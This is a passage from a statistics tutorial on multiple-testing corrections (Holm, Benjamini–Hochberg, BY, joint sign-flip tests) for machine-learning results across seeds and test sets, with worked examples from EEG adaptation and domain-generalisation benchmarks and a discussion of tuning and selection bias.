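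Hemerik proves that Holm's procedure has at most an α chance of producing any false positive. Suppose m₀ of the tests are for gains that don't exist. The probability that any of their p-values is at or below α/m₀ is at most α. Now consider the case where all of them are above α/m₀. When the procedure reaches the first of them, at least m₀ tests remain, so the threshold is at most α/m₀ and the procedure stops without a false positive.

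Neither argument requires the tests to be independent. Holm rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, so Bonferroni's main advantages are that it is easy to apply by eye and comes with matching confidence intervals, each at level 1 − α/m.

With many tests and many real effects, Holm and BH differ considerably. Hemerik applies both procedures to 279 p-values from property sales data. Holm gives 36 significant results and BH gives 58.

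### The same six sets with two-sided tests

The one-sided tests show only that set F had no significant gain, although adaptation lowered accuracy there under every seed. Two-sided tests can detect this harm. They double the p-values for the sets with a gain, and F's p-value becomes 0.0054, the smallest of the six. The BH thresholds are now 0.0083 for F, 0.0167 for A (p = 0.0114) and 0.0250 for B (p = 0.0217). All three p-values fall below their thresholds, so the researchers can report gains on A and B and harm on F.

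The gains on A and B are significant only because of the loss on F. If adaptation had made no difference on F, A would have had rank 1 and B rank 2, and both would have missed their thresholds. BH is working as designed, since the 5% applies to the list of all effects, including the convincing loss on F. But it does not guarantee that at most 5% of the reported *gains* are false. Holm's procedure finds only the loss on F, because A's p-value of 0.0114 is above the threshold of 0.0100.

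Researchers who want to control the false discovery rate at 5% separately for gains and for losses can run BH twice, using one-sided p-values for gains in the first run and for losses in the second. A and B pass in the first run, and only F passes in the second, with a p-value of 0.0027.

Whether we use the t-test or the sign-flip test matters more than whether the tests are one-sided or two-sided. In the one-sided sign-flip test, A and B both have p-values of 0.031, the minimum possible with five seeds, and C, D, E and F have p-values of 0.063, 0.094, 0.41 and 1. None of the six sets passes BH. The first BH threshold above 0.031 is for rank 4, so at least four sets would need a gain under all five seeds for any to pass. With two-sided sign-flip tests, the minimum is 0.063, so no set could ever pass. The evidence for gains on A and B therefore depends on the assumption that gains are normally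 distributed across seeds.

With many tests, adding seeds solves this problem only gradually. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether a language model picks up another model's hidden preference for an animal when it learns only from the scores that model gives its outputs. They ran sign-flip tests on 46 combinations of models, animals and settings, with 8 to 28 pairs of training runs each. In 24 combinations, the one-sided p-value was below 0.05 in one direction or the other, which amounts to a two-sided test at the 10% level. After BH correction, 17 were significant at an FDR of 5%.

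With eight pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.0078, while the threshold for the smallest of the 46 p-values is 0.0011. A combination with eight pairs could therefore be significant only if at least seven others were too. All the significant combinations had 16 pairs or more.

### NeuroAdapt-Bench, where most significant effects were harmful

*Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun, 2026) shows what a one-sided analysis can miss. The paper tests whether test-time adaptation helps large pretrained models that read EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Its benchmark, NeuroAdapt-Bench, covers four models and five data sets. The tasks are to classify events, detect abnormal recordings, detect epileptic seizures, and identify sleep stages from scalp or ear electrodes. No patient in the test data appears in the training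 data.

The study compared three adaptation methods with the unadapted model. Tent adjusts the model's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident. SHOT updates the feature extractor after a pass over the whole test set. T3A leaves the network unchanged and only shifts each class's reference point as test examples arrive.

For each of five seeds, Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of the frozen pretrained model. They measured every result with three metrics and three batch sizes. Because all three batch sizes used the same trained classifier, they averaged the three differences across batch sizes within each seed before testing. That left five paired differences per comparison, as in the constructed example. Three methods, four models, five data sets and three metrics make 180 comparisons. They ran a two-sided paired t-test on each and corrected all 180 together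 with BH.

After the correction, 145 of the 180 comparisons were significant, and 128 of those were losses. The counts by method below come from the entries in their published tables.

| Method | Significant gains | Significant losses | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | 13 | 32 | 15 |
| SHOT | 2 | 47 | 11 |
| Tent | 2 | 49 | 9 |
| All | 17 | 128 | 35 |

Some of the losses were very large. On the event-classification data, Tent lowered the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of the model REVE-Base by 25 points. If Lee and colleagues had tested only for gains, they would have grouped all 128 losses, including this one, with the 35 inconclusive comparisons as "no significant improvement".

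For T3A, the best of the three methods, the conclusion also depends on both the metric and the direction of the test. On the event-classification data, T3A raised the balanced accuracy of the model REVE-Large by 9.5 points. It also lowered Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the correct labels beyond chance, by 0.081, and a version of F1 that gives common classes more weight by 0.044. All three changes were significant, but a one-sided analysis would have reported only the gain. Of the 17 significant gains, 12 were in balanced accuracy.

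The correction changed almost nothing here. With 145 significant results, the BH threshold rises to 145 × 0.05/180 = 0.040, close to the uncorrected 0.05, and no p-value fell between the two. The many losses raised the threshold for the gains, just as the harm on set F raised it for A and B. The p-values can be roughly reconstructed from the published averages and intervals, and if they are recomputed with one-sided tests for gains, BH would keep only about 7 of the 17 gains, all from T3A.

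The other ten gains may still be real. One-sided BH allows for a false gain in any of the 180 comparisons, but a comparison where adaptation does serious harm will hardly ever produce one. False gains come mainly from comparisons with no real effect, and there are probably few of these. About 36 would be enough to explain the 35 inconclusive results. Each would produce a false gain with probability 0.02, half the two-sided threshold, so we would expect about 0.7 false gains among the 17. This estimate assumes that the t-test is reliable with five seeds. With two-sided sign-flip tests, none of the 180 comparisons could have been significant, not even the 25-point loss.

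### Which comparisons belong in one family

Lee and colleagues put every comparison with the unadapted model into one family. Other papers form a family for each table or each claim, and this choice can change which gains are significant. Suppose the researchers in the constructed example had printed A, B and C in one table and D, E and F in another, and corrected each table separately. The thresholds for three tests are 0.0167, 0.0333 and 0.0500, so A, B and C would all pass. The split alone would make the gain on C significant, and the same would happen with Holm's procedure.

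Many papers form families by claim. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects the 16 tests behind its main claims together, covering two software backends, two models and four data sets. It puts 24 checks, each leaving out one ingredient of its score, into another family, on the grounds that they probe a claim it has already tested. It reports both Holm and BH p-values for the 16 main tests. Only one of them lost significance after correction, a control on arithmetic problems where no effect was expected.

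*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines flaws in a benchmark of whether models give in when users push back, applies Holm's procedure with three different families of comparisons, and the verdict on one result depends on the family. The paper rejects the widest family, which contains every comparison it makes, because a replication would then count as a new test and make the original claim harder to establish. It adopts a narrower family with one main test per model and flaw. The reasoning is sound, since a check that can only confirm an existing claim gives no new opportunity for a false one. The paper also reports all three versions, so readers who prefer another family can see its results.

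*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, corrects within each of its main hypotheses but not across them. One reason it gives is that the hypotheses are logically independent. That is a good reason to report them separately, but it doesn't prevent false positives from accumulating. With three independent families of tests at 5% each, the chance of a false positive somewhere in the paper is up to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Its other reason is that a wider correction would make its preplanned test less likely to detect a real effect, a trade-off that readers can weigh for themselves.

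*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) argues that researchers should control the error rate separately for each claim they actually make. On this view, a paper claiming that adaptation helps on set C needs one test at the 0.05 level, whatever other tests the researchers ran. A paper claiming that adaptation helps on at least one of six sets needs a correction, because a false positive on any of the six would appear to support the claim.

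This is a useful way to think about what a claim requires, and some claims about several test sets need no correction at all.

- If researchers named A, B and C in advance and claim a gain on *all three*, they can test each at 0.05. The claim fails if any test fails, so extra tests make a false claim less likely.
- If they claim a gain *on average* over the six sets, they can average the six differences within each seed and run one test. In the constructed example the average gain is 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.054.

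Correcting only for the stated claim is a problem because papers on distribution shift seldom state the claim beforehand. Researchers test six sets, see that C came out well, and then write about C, though any of the other five could have taken its place. For a reader, the family consists of every comparison that the paper would have presented as a success if it had come out well.

The opposite mistake is to build a family from results that are already significant. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies BH to a list of its 30 headline results, and all 30 remain significant. BH could not have removed any of them, because when every p-value in a family is at or below 0.05, the largest one meets the last threshold, m × 0.05/m = 0.05, and all the others pass with it. In the constructed example, BH would likewise keep every result in a family of A, B and C. The tabular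 study's conclusions don't depend on this check, because it also corrects within families that include the failures. Its 30 p-values are all below 0.001, so they would pass even in a family of 1,500 tests.

Dropping test sets after seeing the results shrinks the family in a similar way, and no correction can account for the missing tests. Researchers can avoid the problem by listing the tests in the family before they train any models.

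### Easy wins

BH also has a weakness when a family is too large, because added tests with tiny p-values can let a borderline result pass. Suppose the researchers add nine test sets with severe noise and blur, where adaptation often raises accuracy by more than ten points, and all nine have tiny p-values. The family now has 15 tests, and C moves from rank 3 to rank 12. Its threshold rises from 0.025 to 12 × 0.05/15 = 0.040, so its p-value of 0.0393 passes. With only eight added sets, C would narrowly miss its threshold.

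Nothing about C has changed. Its five differences are the same, and the new sets carry no information about whether adaptation works on C.

The FDR of the longer list is still under control, because the nine certain successes keep the proportion of false discoveries low. But readers already believe those successes and look instead at the doubtful results, where the errors are. If adaptation does nothing on A to F and all the tests are independent, BH has a 5% chance of declaring any of those six significant when they are the whole family. With the nine certain successes added, a p-value of 10 × 0.05/15 = 0.033 is enough for the first doubtful set to pass, and the chance that at least one of the six passes is about 18%.

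Adding sets on which adaptation does nothing has the opposite effect. If nine such sets were added, all with p-values above 0.1, the thresholds for A and B would fall to 0.0033 and 0.0067, and neither gain would be significant.

With Holm's procedure, adding easy test sets with obvious gains doesn't change which of the other gains are significant. Once the nine obvious gains pass, six tests remain and A is compared with 0.05/6, just as it would be without the easy sets. Either way, A passes and B doesn't. Researchers who prefer BH can get the same protection by putting the severe conditions in a separate family, provided they decide which ones are severe without looking at the gains.

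### BH or Holm for a few planned claims

Krishnamachari recommends BH as the default for papers that run many tests and report which are significant. *The Statistical Compass* recommends BH for screening and Holm for confirmatory claims, where researchers set out to establish something specific. Mapping the 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C is screening. Nobody will deploy a model because of one condition, and a few false entries do little damage as long as most of the map is right. A paper that claims gains on two or three named test sets is closer to a confirmatory study, because readers will repeat each claim separately and one false claim in three is a serious error.

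BH detects more real gains than Holm, but the advantage can be small with few tests. BH gains power only when several effects are real. If only one of six gains is real, both methods require a p-value of about 0.0083 to detect it. In the constructed example, the methods reach different conclusions only for B, whose adjusted p-value is 0.033 with BH and 0.054 with Holm. An honest report would give both values, since the evidence for B is the same either way.

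*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* ran two-sided sign-flip tests on its six planned comparisons, with eight seeds each, and applied the Holm correction. In four comparisons its method won under all eight seeds, which gives the smallest possible p-value, 2/256. Holm multiplies the smallest of the six p-values by six, so these four gains have an adjusted p-value of 0.047, just below the 0.05 threshold. With a seventh planned comparison or one fewer seed, no gain could have been significant under Holm, however large. BH would have given the same four results an adjusted p-value of 0.012.

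A stricter correction is the cautious choice only when the claim is that an effect exists. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models anticipate needs that users haven't stated, tests all 36 pairwise correlations among three scores of its own and six existing benchmarks across 16 models. One of its scores, Recovery, correlated significantly with three of the six existing benchmarks without a correction and with BH, but with none after Holm. The paper takes this as a sign that Recovery measures something the existing benchmarks miss. Holm is the lenient choice for that conclusion because it makes correlations easier to dismiss. With only 16 models, fairly strong correlations can fail to reach significance.

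Likewise, to show that adaptation does no harm on a test set like E, researchers need a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any loss that would matter. E's average gain is 0.06 points, and its 95% interval runs from −0.39 to 0.51, so a loss of a third of a point remains possible.

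## Correlated comparisons and what they do to the correction

The simple proof that BH keeps the FDR below 5% assumes independent tests, but the six tests in the constructed example all use the same five trained models. Adaptation improved the seed 3 model by 1.1 points on set A and 0.7 on set B, but improved the seed 2 model by only 0.2 and 0.1. A new batch of seeds that produced more models like the seed 3 model would raise both average gains.

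### Where the correlation comes from

The correlation between the paired differences on two test sets measures how strongly those differences vary together. The five differences on A deviate from their mean by 0.2, −0.5, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, and those on B deviate from theirs by 0.2, −0.3, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1. The products of matching deviations add up to 0.32. Dividing by √(0.50 × 0.24), where 0.50 and 0.24 are the sums of squared deviations, gives a correlation of 0.92. The table shows all 15 correlations.

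| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.92 | | | | |
| C | 0.87 | 0.88 | | | |
| D | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.97 | | |
| E | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 | |
| F | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.88 | −0.80 | −0.87 |

Gains on sets A to E rise and fall together, but the models that gain most on A lose most on F. This would happen if adaptation changed some models more than others, helping under most shifts and hurting under one. Real data would not produce a correlation of exactly −1. Five seeds also give only a rough estimate of the correlation, and an observed 0.92 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to above 0.99.

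A shared baseline is another source of correlation. Suppose a paper compares two new methods with one baseline, and that all three accuracies are independent with the same variance σ². If the baseline draws poor seeds, both methods look better. The covariance of the two differences is the variance of the baseline, σ², and each difference has variance 2σ², so their correlation is 0.5. Pairing by seed doesn't change this if each pair of accuracies has the same correlation ρ, because the covariance and the variances all shrink by the same factor, 1 − ρ.

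Researchers often run ablations as a chain, adding one component at a time and comparing each version with the one before. A shared model then produces negative correlation instead, because the second version is the new method in one comparison and the baseline in the next. A lucky run of that version inflates the first gain and deflates the second. If the versions' results are independent and equally variable, the correlation is −0.5. Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2022), in *Multiple testing under negative dependence*, list ordered comparisons of this kind among the sources of negative dependence, along with round-robin tournaments and comparisons of each value with the average of all the values. With six equally variable methods, comparing each with the average would give any two comparisons a correlation of −0.2. Comparing every version with the same baseline avoids the negative correlation in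 both cases.

Metrics calculated from the same predictions are correlated too, usually positively, because a model that gets more answers right tends to score higher on all of them. Metrics that weight the classes differently can move in opposite directions, as when T3A raised balanced accuracy but lowered Cohen's kappa in the EEG benchmark of Lee and colleagues.

That benchmark combines most of these sources. Its 180 comparisons come from 20 combinations of model and data set, each with its own trained classifiers. Within a combination, three methods and three metrics give nine comparisons that share the same unadapted classifiers. Random variation in one combination is largely unrelated to variation in another, so the table behaves more like 20 blocks than 180 separate tests.

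### False positives in clusters

Correlation doesn't change the expected number of false positives, which is 0.3 for six tests of a method that gives no gain, but it changes how they are spread across experiments. If the six test statistics are independent, 26% of experiments contain at least one false positive. If they are normal with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, about 19% do, with an average of 1.6 false positives in each of those experiments. If they are perfectly correlated, 5% of experiments contain false positives, each with six.

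The gains on A, B and C are therefore not three independent confirmations. The average correlation among A to E is 0.86, so by the formula for correlated runs, the five measurements carry as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.86), or about 1.1, independent ones. If chance inflated the gain on one set across the five seeds, it probably inflated the gains on the others too.

### When positive correlation is harmless

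Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that BH still controls the FDR under a form of positive dependence. One-sided tests with normally distributed statistics meet this condition if every comparison without a real gain is nonnegatively correlated with every other comparison. Comparisons with real gains may be correlated with each other in any way. The FDR is then at most α × m₀/m, the same limit as for independent tests, where m₀ of the m comparisons have no real gain.

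The condition requires that if a comparison with no true gain has a higher statistic than expected, the expected statistics of the other comparisons stay the same or rise.

This is enough because it repairs the one step in the proof that needs independence. Let Rᵢ again be the number of significant results after replacing the p-value pᵢ of a worthless comparison i with zero, and let tₖ = kα/m be the BH threshold for rank k. In general, the expected contribution of i to the share of false positives is

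(α/m) × Σ P(Rᵢ = k | pᵢ ≤ tₖ),

summed over k from 1 to m. With independent tests the condition makes no difference, and the probabilities add up to 1. Under positive dependence, each term is

P(Rᵢ ≥ k | pᵢ ≤ tₖ) − P(Rᵢ ≥ k + 1 | pᵢ ≤ tₖ).

Relaxing the condition from pᵢ ≤ tₖ to pᵢ ≤ tₖ₊₁ admits larger values of pᵢ, and under positive dependence these don't make small p-values in the other comparisons more likely. So the subtracted probability, P(Rᵢ ≥ k + 1 | pᵢ ≤ tₖ), is at least P(Rᵢ ≥ k + 1 | pᵢ ≤ tₖ₊₁), which is the first probability in the next term. The subtraction in each term therefore cancels at least the first probability in the next, and the sum can't exceed 1.

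Benjamini and Yekutieli list comparing many treatments with a single control among the cases their result covers. Their opening example is a clinical trial of clodronate that measured 18 outcomes in the same patients, much as one set of trained models can be scored on many test sets. The trial's report called all six p-values below 0.05 significant, without a correction. BH keeps four of the six, and Bonferroni keeps two.

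In the constructed example, set F breaks the condition because it is negatively correlated with all the others and a one-sided test for gains counts it as a comparison without a gain. This does little harm because adaptation lowers accuracy on F by an average of 0.60 points, with a standard error of 0.11. If the true loss is near that size, F will almost never produce a false gain. BH then works as if it were applied at a level of 5/6 × 5%, or 4.2%, to A through E alone, which are positively correlated with each other.

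### A correction for any dependence

For all other cases, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that BH still controls the FDR if researchers divide α by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

For six tests this sum is 2.45, so the BY correction runs BH at 0.05/2.45, or 0.0204. The thresholds for the two smallest p-values become 0.0034 and 0.0068. A has a p-value of 0.0057 and B of 0.0109, so both miss their thresholds, as do the other four. The adjusted p-value for A and B rises from 0.033 to 0.080.

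The divisor is 3.6 with 20 tests and 4.9 with the 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. Chi and colleagues write that they have rarely seen anyone use the correction, because it reduces power so much. When no effect is real, the full divisor is necessary under a joint distribution that Benjamini and Yekutieli themselves describe as bizarre and rarely encountered in practice.

For a short table, Holm's procedure is usually the better protection. It is also valid under any dependence between the tests, and A still passes. The BY thresholds exceed Holm's first threshold of 0.0083 only from the third rank onwards, so BY can be more powerful than Holm only when at least three gains are convincing.

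### The worst cases found in 2026

Positive correlation doesn't give the same protection to two-sided tests, because a two-sided p-value is small when the statistic is far from zero in either direction. Suppose a comparison with no true gain is positively correlated with one that has a real gain. When the first statistic falls far below zero by chance, its p-value is small, but the second statistic tends to shrink toward zero, which makes its p-value larger.

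For about twenty years, statisticians nevertheless believed that BH controlled the FDR for two-sided normal tests with any correlations, because simulations kept supporting it. *On Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing* (Sarkar, 2023) proved part of the conjecture, for modified versions of BH and for correlations known in advance. In July 2026, Edgar Dobriban disproved the full conjecture in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, using a counterexample found by the language model GPT-5.6 Pro. In this example, 96% of the comparisons have no effect, and the other 4% have real effects that lie 2.4 or 4.4 standard errors above zero. One random factor pushes the comparisons with no effect in one direction and those with real effects in the other. With a nominal level of 0.01 and enough tests, the FDR exceeds 0.0104.

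*Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not* (Sun, 2026) traces the excess false positives to the 6% of cases in which the common factor is 1.5 or higher. In those cases, the factor moves comparisons with no real effect away from zero and real effects towards it, and the average share of false positives rises to between 4% and 6%, against a nominal 1%. With very many tests, the share exceeds 90% once the factor is above 3.5, but such values are rare. In the other 94% of cases, BH makes fewer errors than its nominal level allows.

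An excess of 4% over the nominal level would be a minor concern, but the excess can be larger. In *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, Lei (2026) built examples in which the FDR comes as close as desired to the following values.

| Nominal level | Two-sided tests | One-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.081 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.018 |

The true worst cases are at least this bad. The excess grows relative to the nominal level as that level falls, so no fixed multiple of the level is a safe bound. The one-sided example requires negative correlation. Its worthless comparisons are positively correlated with each other and negatively correlated with the real gains, so in unlucky experiments many worthless comparisons look good just when the real gains look weak.

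All of these examples need a very large number of tests, and Lei's values are limits that they approach as that number grows. When Dobriban simulated the counterexample, the estimated FDR was indistinguishable from 0.01 with 5,000 and 10,000 tests. An excess became visible only with 20,000 tests, where the estimate was 0.01036. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, calculated the FDR for a similar arrangement of 199 comparisons with no real effect and one with a real effect. At a nominal level of 0.05, the FDR was slightly below nominal for both one-sided and two-sided tests. At 0.005, it exceeded the nominal level by about 1% for one-sided tests and 0.3% for two-sided tests.

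### The average and the single study

The FDR is an average over many repetitions of an experiment, and Sun shows that correlation affects this average far less than it affects any single repetition. For a single study, the share of false positives among the significant results is

α × π₀ × (share of worthless comparisons with a p-value below the BH cut-off) / (the cut-off),

where π₀ is the share of all comparisons that are worthless. For any cut-off fixed in advance, the last two parts have an average ratio of 1, whatever the correlations, because each worthless comparison falls below a cut-off c with probability c. The average can therefore go wrong only if the cut-off that BH chooses is linked to the luck of the worthless comparisons. Usually this link is harmless. An unlucky data set produces more false positives but also more significant results in total, and the ratio partly corrects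 itself.

Correlation between tests can push the share of false positives in a single study far from its average, and the correction does not guard against this. In Sun's simulations with 10,000 two-sided tests and typical correlations of 0.1, the average share of false positives stayed within 1% of its expected value, but its standard deviation was 58% of that value. The share varied more with the stronger correlations of real gene measurements. BH at a nominal 10% gave an average share of 8% over 1,000 data sets, but the average was 27% in the fifth of data sets with the highest shares and 1.5% in the fifth with the lowest.

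These results concern thousands of tests, and in a short table the share of false positives can take even fewer values. If BH declares two gains significant, the share is 0, one half or 1. The strong correlation between A and B makes one half less likely, because the same lucky seeds would have produced both gains. An FDR of 5% is then closer to a 5% chance that every gain on the list is false than to a guarantee that 95% of the gains on each list are real.

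### What is proved for t-tests with five seeds

Lei and Dobriban assume normal statistics with known variances in their worst cases. In the constructed example, the researchers estimate a separate standard deviation for each test set from five differences, and they don't know the correlations. Benjamini and Yekutieli also cover the multivariate t distribution, but in that case all comparisons share one estimate of the standard deviation. Sarkar's result for t-statistics likewise requires the variances and correlations to be known except for one common factor.

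The general theorem on positive dependence does not require normality, so it would cover paired t-tests that meet its condition, but positive correlation between the differences doesn't guarantee that they do. When one test set has an unusually small estimated standard deviation, a strongly correlated set will tend to have a small one too. A small standard deviation pushes each t-statistic further from zero in whichever direction it already lies, so a negative one becomes more negative. The evidence for t-tests comes from simulation. Benjamini and Yekutieli cite a 1997 study in which BH controlled the FDR for equally correlated normal statistics, including some with estimated standard deviations.

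Holm's procedure and the BY correction don't need a result of this kind because they hold under any dependence between the p-values. They do require each p-value to be valid by itself, and with five seeds that is the assumption most likely to fail.

### The risk in a table of six to twenty comparisons

The proof behind the BY correction also limits how far the FDR of ordinary BH can rise above its nominal level when there are few comparisons. At a nominal level α, the FDR is at most α × m₀/m times the BY divisor. The table gives this bound for α = 0.05, next to the limit under independence or positive dependence.

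| Comparisons | Comparisons without a gain | Limit if independent or positively dependent | Ceiling for any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 3 | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 6 | 5.0% | 12.3% |
| 20 | 5 | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 10 | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| 20 | 20 | 5.0% | 18.0% |

In tables of up to 20 comparisons, the FDR stays below 5% under any correlations if the method really helps in at least three quarters of them. Wei showed that one-sided normal tests can reach the highest FDR possible under any correlations when the method doesn't help in one comparison. If the method helps in none of them, that maximum is two to four times the nominal level, but the FDR is far lower under the kind of correlations that test sets produce.

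An extreme version of the constructed example can be used to check this. Suppose A to E move in perfect step, F moves exactly the opposite way, and adaptation has no average effect on any of them. A to E then share one p-value, and BH declares all five significant if it is at most 5 × 0.05/6, or 0.0417. F passes alone if its own p-value is at most 0.0083. The two events can't happen together, so the chance of any false gain is 0.0417 + 0.0083 = 0.05, exactly the nominal level. If A to E have real gains and F doesn't, the FDR is at most 2.0%. If only F has a real gain, the FDR is at most 4.9%. These figures also hold for t-tests, because they assume only that each p-value is valid.

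Negative correlation matters when a method trades accuracy on one set for accuracy on another. For example, a method that makes a classifier predict rare classes more often will gain on test sets where those classes are common and lose where they are rare, and the runs that shift predictions most will show the largest gains and losses. A one-sided test is safe on sets where the average effect is a clear loss, as on F. It is doubtful on sets where gains and losses roughly cancel, because the theorem doesn't cover them and chance can make them look like successes. Researchers who expect such a trade-off can use Holm's procedure instead.

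For most tables of six to twenty comparisons, dependence is a smaller problem than inaccurate p-values. A skewed distribution of gains can distort a t-test with five seeds more than any realistic correlation between test sets distorts the BH procedure.

### Resampling whole seeds

Researchers can also use the data to account for the correlations by extending the sign-flip test to several test sets. Each flip must apply to all six of a seed's paired differences at once, which preserves the correlations between sets. If adaptation makes no difference on any set, the adapted and unadapted versions of a model are interchangeable on all six sets together, so the flipped data are as likely as the real data.

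1. List all 32 ways to assign plus and minus signs to the five seeds.
2. For each assignment, compute the t-statistic on all six sets and note the largest.
3. The adjusted p-value of a set is the share of assignments whose largest t-statistic is at least as high as that set's own t-statistic in the real data.

This controls the family-wise error rate, even when the method has real effects on some sets, provided that the differences on the other sets are jointly symmetric around zero. On set A the observed t is 4.43. Two of the 32 assignments give some set a t-statistic at least that large. One is the real data, and the other flips all five seeds, which turns the loss on F into a gain with t = 5.48. The adjusted p-value for A is therefore 2/32, or 0.063. For B it is 3/32, or 0.094, because a third assignment, which flips seeds 2 and 5, gives E a t-statistic of 4.24, above B's 3.65.

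Neither gain is significant, but the joint test compares well with separate sign-flip tests. A's own sign-flip test gives a p-value of 1/32, which Holm or Bonferroni would multiply by six to get 0.19. The joint test makes a smaller correction because results on the six test sets are correlated, so testing all of them adds few extra chances of a lucky result. With five seeds, its smallest possible p-value is 1/32 for any number of test sets. If a sixth seed followed the same pattern as the first five, A's adjusted p-value would fall to 2/64, or 0.031.

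Joint flipping, like the ordinary sign-flip test, assumes that gains are symmetric. A joint bootstrap, which draws whole seeds with replacement, avoids this assumption. *Asymptotic control of FWER under Gaussian assumption* (2020) mentions bootstrap and subsampling procedures from 2008 that control the FDR under dependence. But with five seeds, about 10% of bootstrap samples contain only one or two different seeds, so their standard deviations are zero or meaningless. The bootstrap becomes useful with a few dozen seeds, more than most papers on distribution shift can run.

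## Tuning, selection and reporting choices the tests cannot see

Researchers can account for correlated test sets by resampling whole seeds, but they cannot correct for tuning, selection and reporting choices from the final accuracies alone. A p-value is valid only for a comparison they fixed in advance. If they would have reported another setting, seed or test set had the results been different, their actual procedure was to try several options and report the best.

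In the constructed example, test-time adaptation needs a learning rate. Suppose the researchers try ten learning rates on set A, none of which helps, and report the one with the largest average gain. If the ten results were independent, the probability that at least one had a p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The results share five trained models, so the true probability is lower, but still well above 5%. The unadapted model has no adaptation learning rate to tune, so this selection favors only the new method.

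### Tuning the method more than the baseline

If researchers try fifty hyperparameter settings for their own method, keep the best one, and copy the baseline's settings from an old paper, part of the measured gain comes from the extra tuning. Every run of the method uses the tuned settings, so this part of the gain appears under every seed and the paired t-test counts it as consistent.

The strong baseline of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggests how large the effect of tuning can be, though tuning was only one of its advantages. It beat the best published result of a specialised method by 2.0 points on Office-Home and by 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 points on three other data sets.

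Giving each method the same number of tuning trials can still favor one of them, because the range of settings searched also matters. Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trace contradictory rankings of optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights during training, to differences in how earlier studies searched for settings. The optimizer Adam, for example, adapts its step size to each weight, and a setting called ε controls how strongly. With a very large ε, Adam turns into the simpler method it is compared with, so a wide enough search can never make it look worse than that method.

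Naganuma and colleagues kept ε in the range where Adam still adapts and compared over 20,000 models. Adaptive optimizers did worse on shifted data in 10 of 12 tasks, although accuracy on in-distribution data did not differ significantly. These results apply to Adam as people normally use it. A study with no limit on ε would address a different question, and readers can't tell from a p-value which question a study tested.

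### DomainBed and its three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released the DomainBed benchmark in 2020 to try to remove these imbalances. Each of its seven image data sets consists of several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. Each domain in turn serves as the shifted test set while the networks train on the others. For each method and held-out domain, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings and trained a network with each. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, because a method could otherwise win through a lucky search.

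They chose among the 20 settings in three ways.

- **Training-domain validation.** They set aside 20% of the images from each training domain and kept the network with the highest accuracy on them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out.** For each setting, they trained extra networks that each skipped one training domain, and measured accuracy on the skipped domains. They then retrained with the best setting on all training domains.
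- **Test-domain validation.** They chose with labelled images from the shifted test domain itself. They call this rule an oracle, do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, and allowed each method only 20 looks at those labels.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven data sets.

| Selection rule | Standard training | Best of eight specialised methods | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
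| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 0.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 0.9 |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.4% | 0.5 |

No specialised method led by more than a point under any selection rule, and under the first rule six of the eight scored below standard training. The selection rule affected accuracy far more than the method did. The accuracy of standard training changed by 5.1 points between the second rule and the third. A paper that used the third rule for its own method and the first for the baseline would report a gain of about two points even if its method were identical to standard training.

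The selection rule can also create or remove a gain when both methods follow it. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training, but the relationship reverses in the test domain. Invariant risk minimisation, a method designed to ignore such misleading cues, scored 70.2% with test-domain validation, against 58.5% for standard training. With training-domain validation, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. Both pairs of scores come from the same kind of search, so the 11.7-point gain depended on having labels from the shifted domain. With standard errors of 0.2 and 0.3 points, that gain would have been highly significant in a test.

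### Choosing the checkpoint with the shifted labels

A network's performance on shifted data can change a lot from one epoch to the next, so the choice of epoch is another selection. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) tested methods meant to make image classifiers rely on shape instead of texture. They trained each method ten times on ImageNet and measured accuracy after every epoch on silhouettes, edge drawings and images whose texture contradicts their shape. They then compared the best epoch on the shifted test set with the epoch a researcher would pick using in-distribution validation images.

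For the four methods in this comparison, the best epoch was 1.3 to 11.7 points better. On edge drawings, standard training scored 32.6% at its best epoch and 22.6% at the validation epoch. InfoDrop, one of the specialised methods, scored 31.7% and 19.0%, so it lost to standard training under either rule. However, InfoDrop would have appeared to win by 9.1 points if its best epoch had been compared with standard training's validation epoch.

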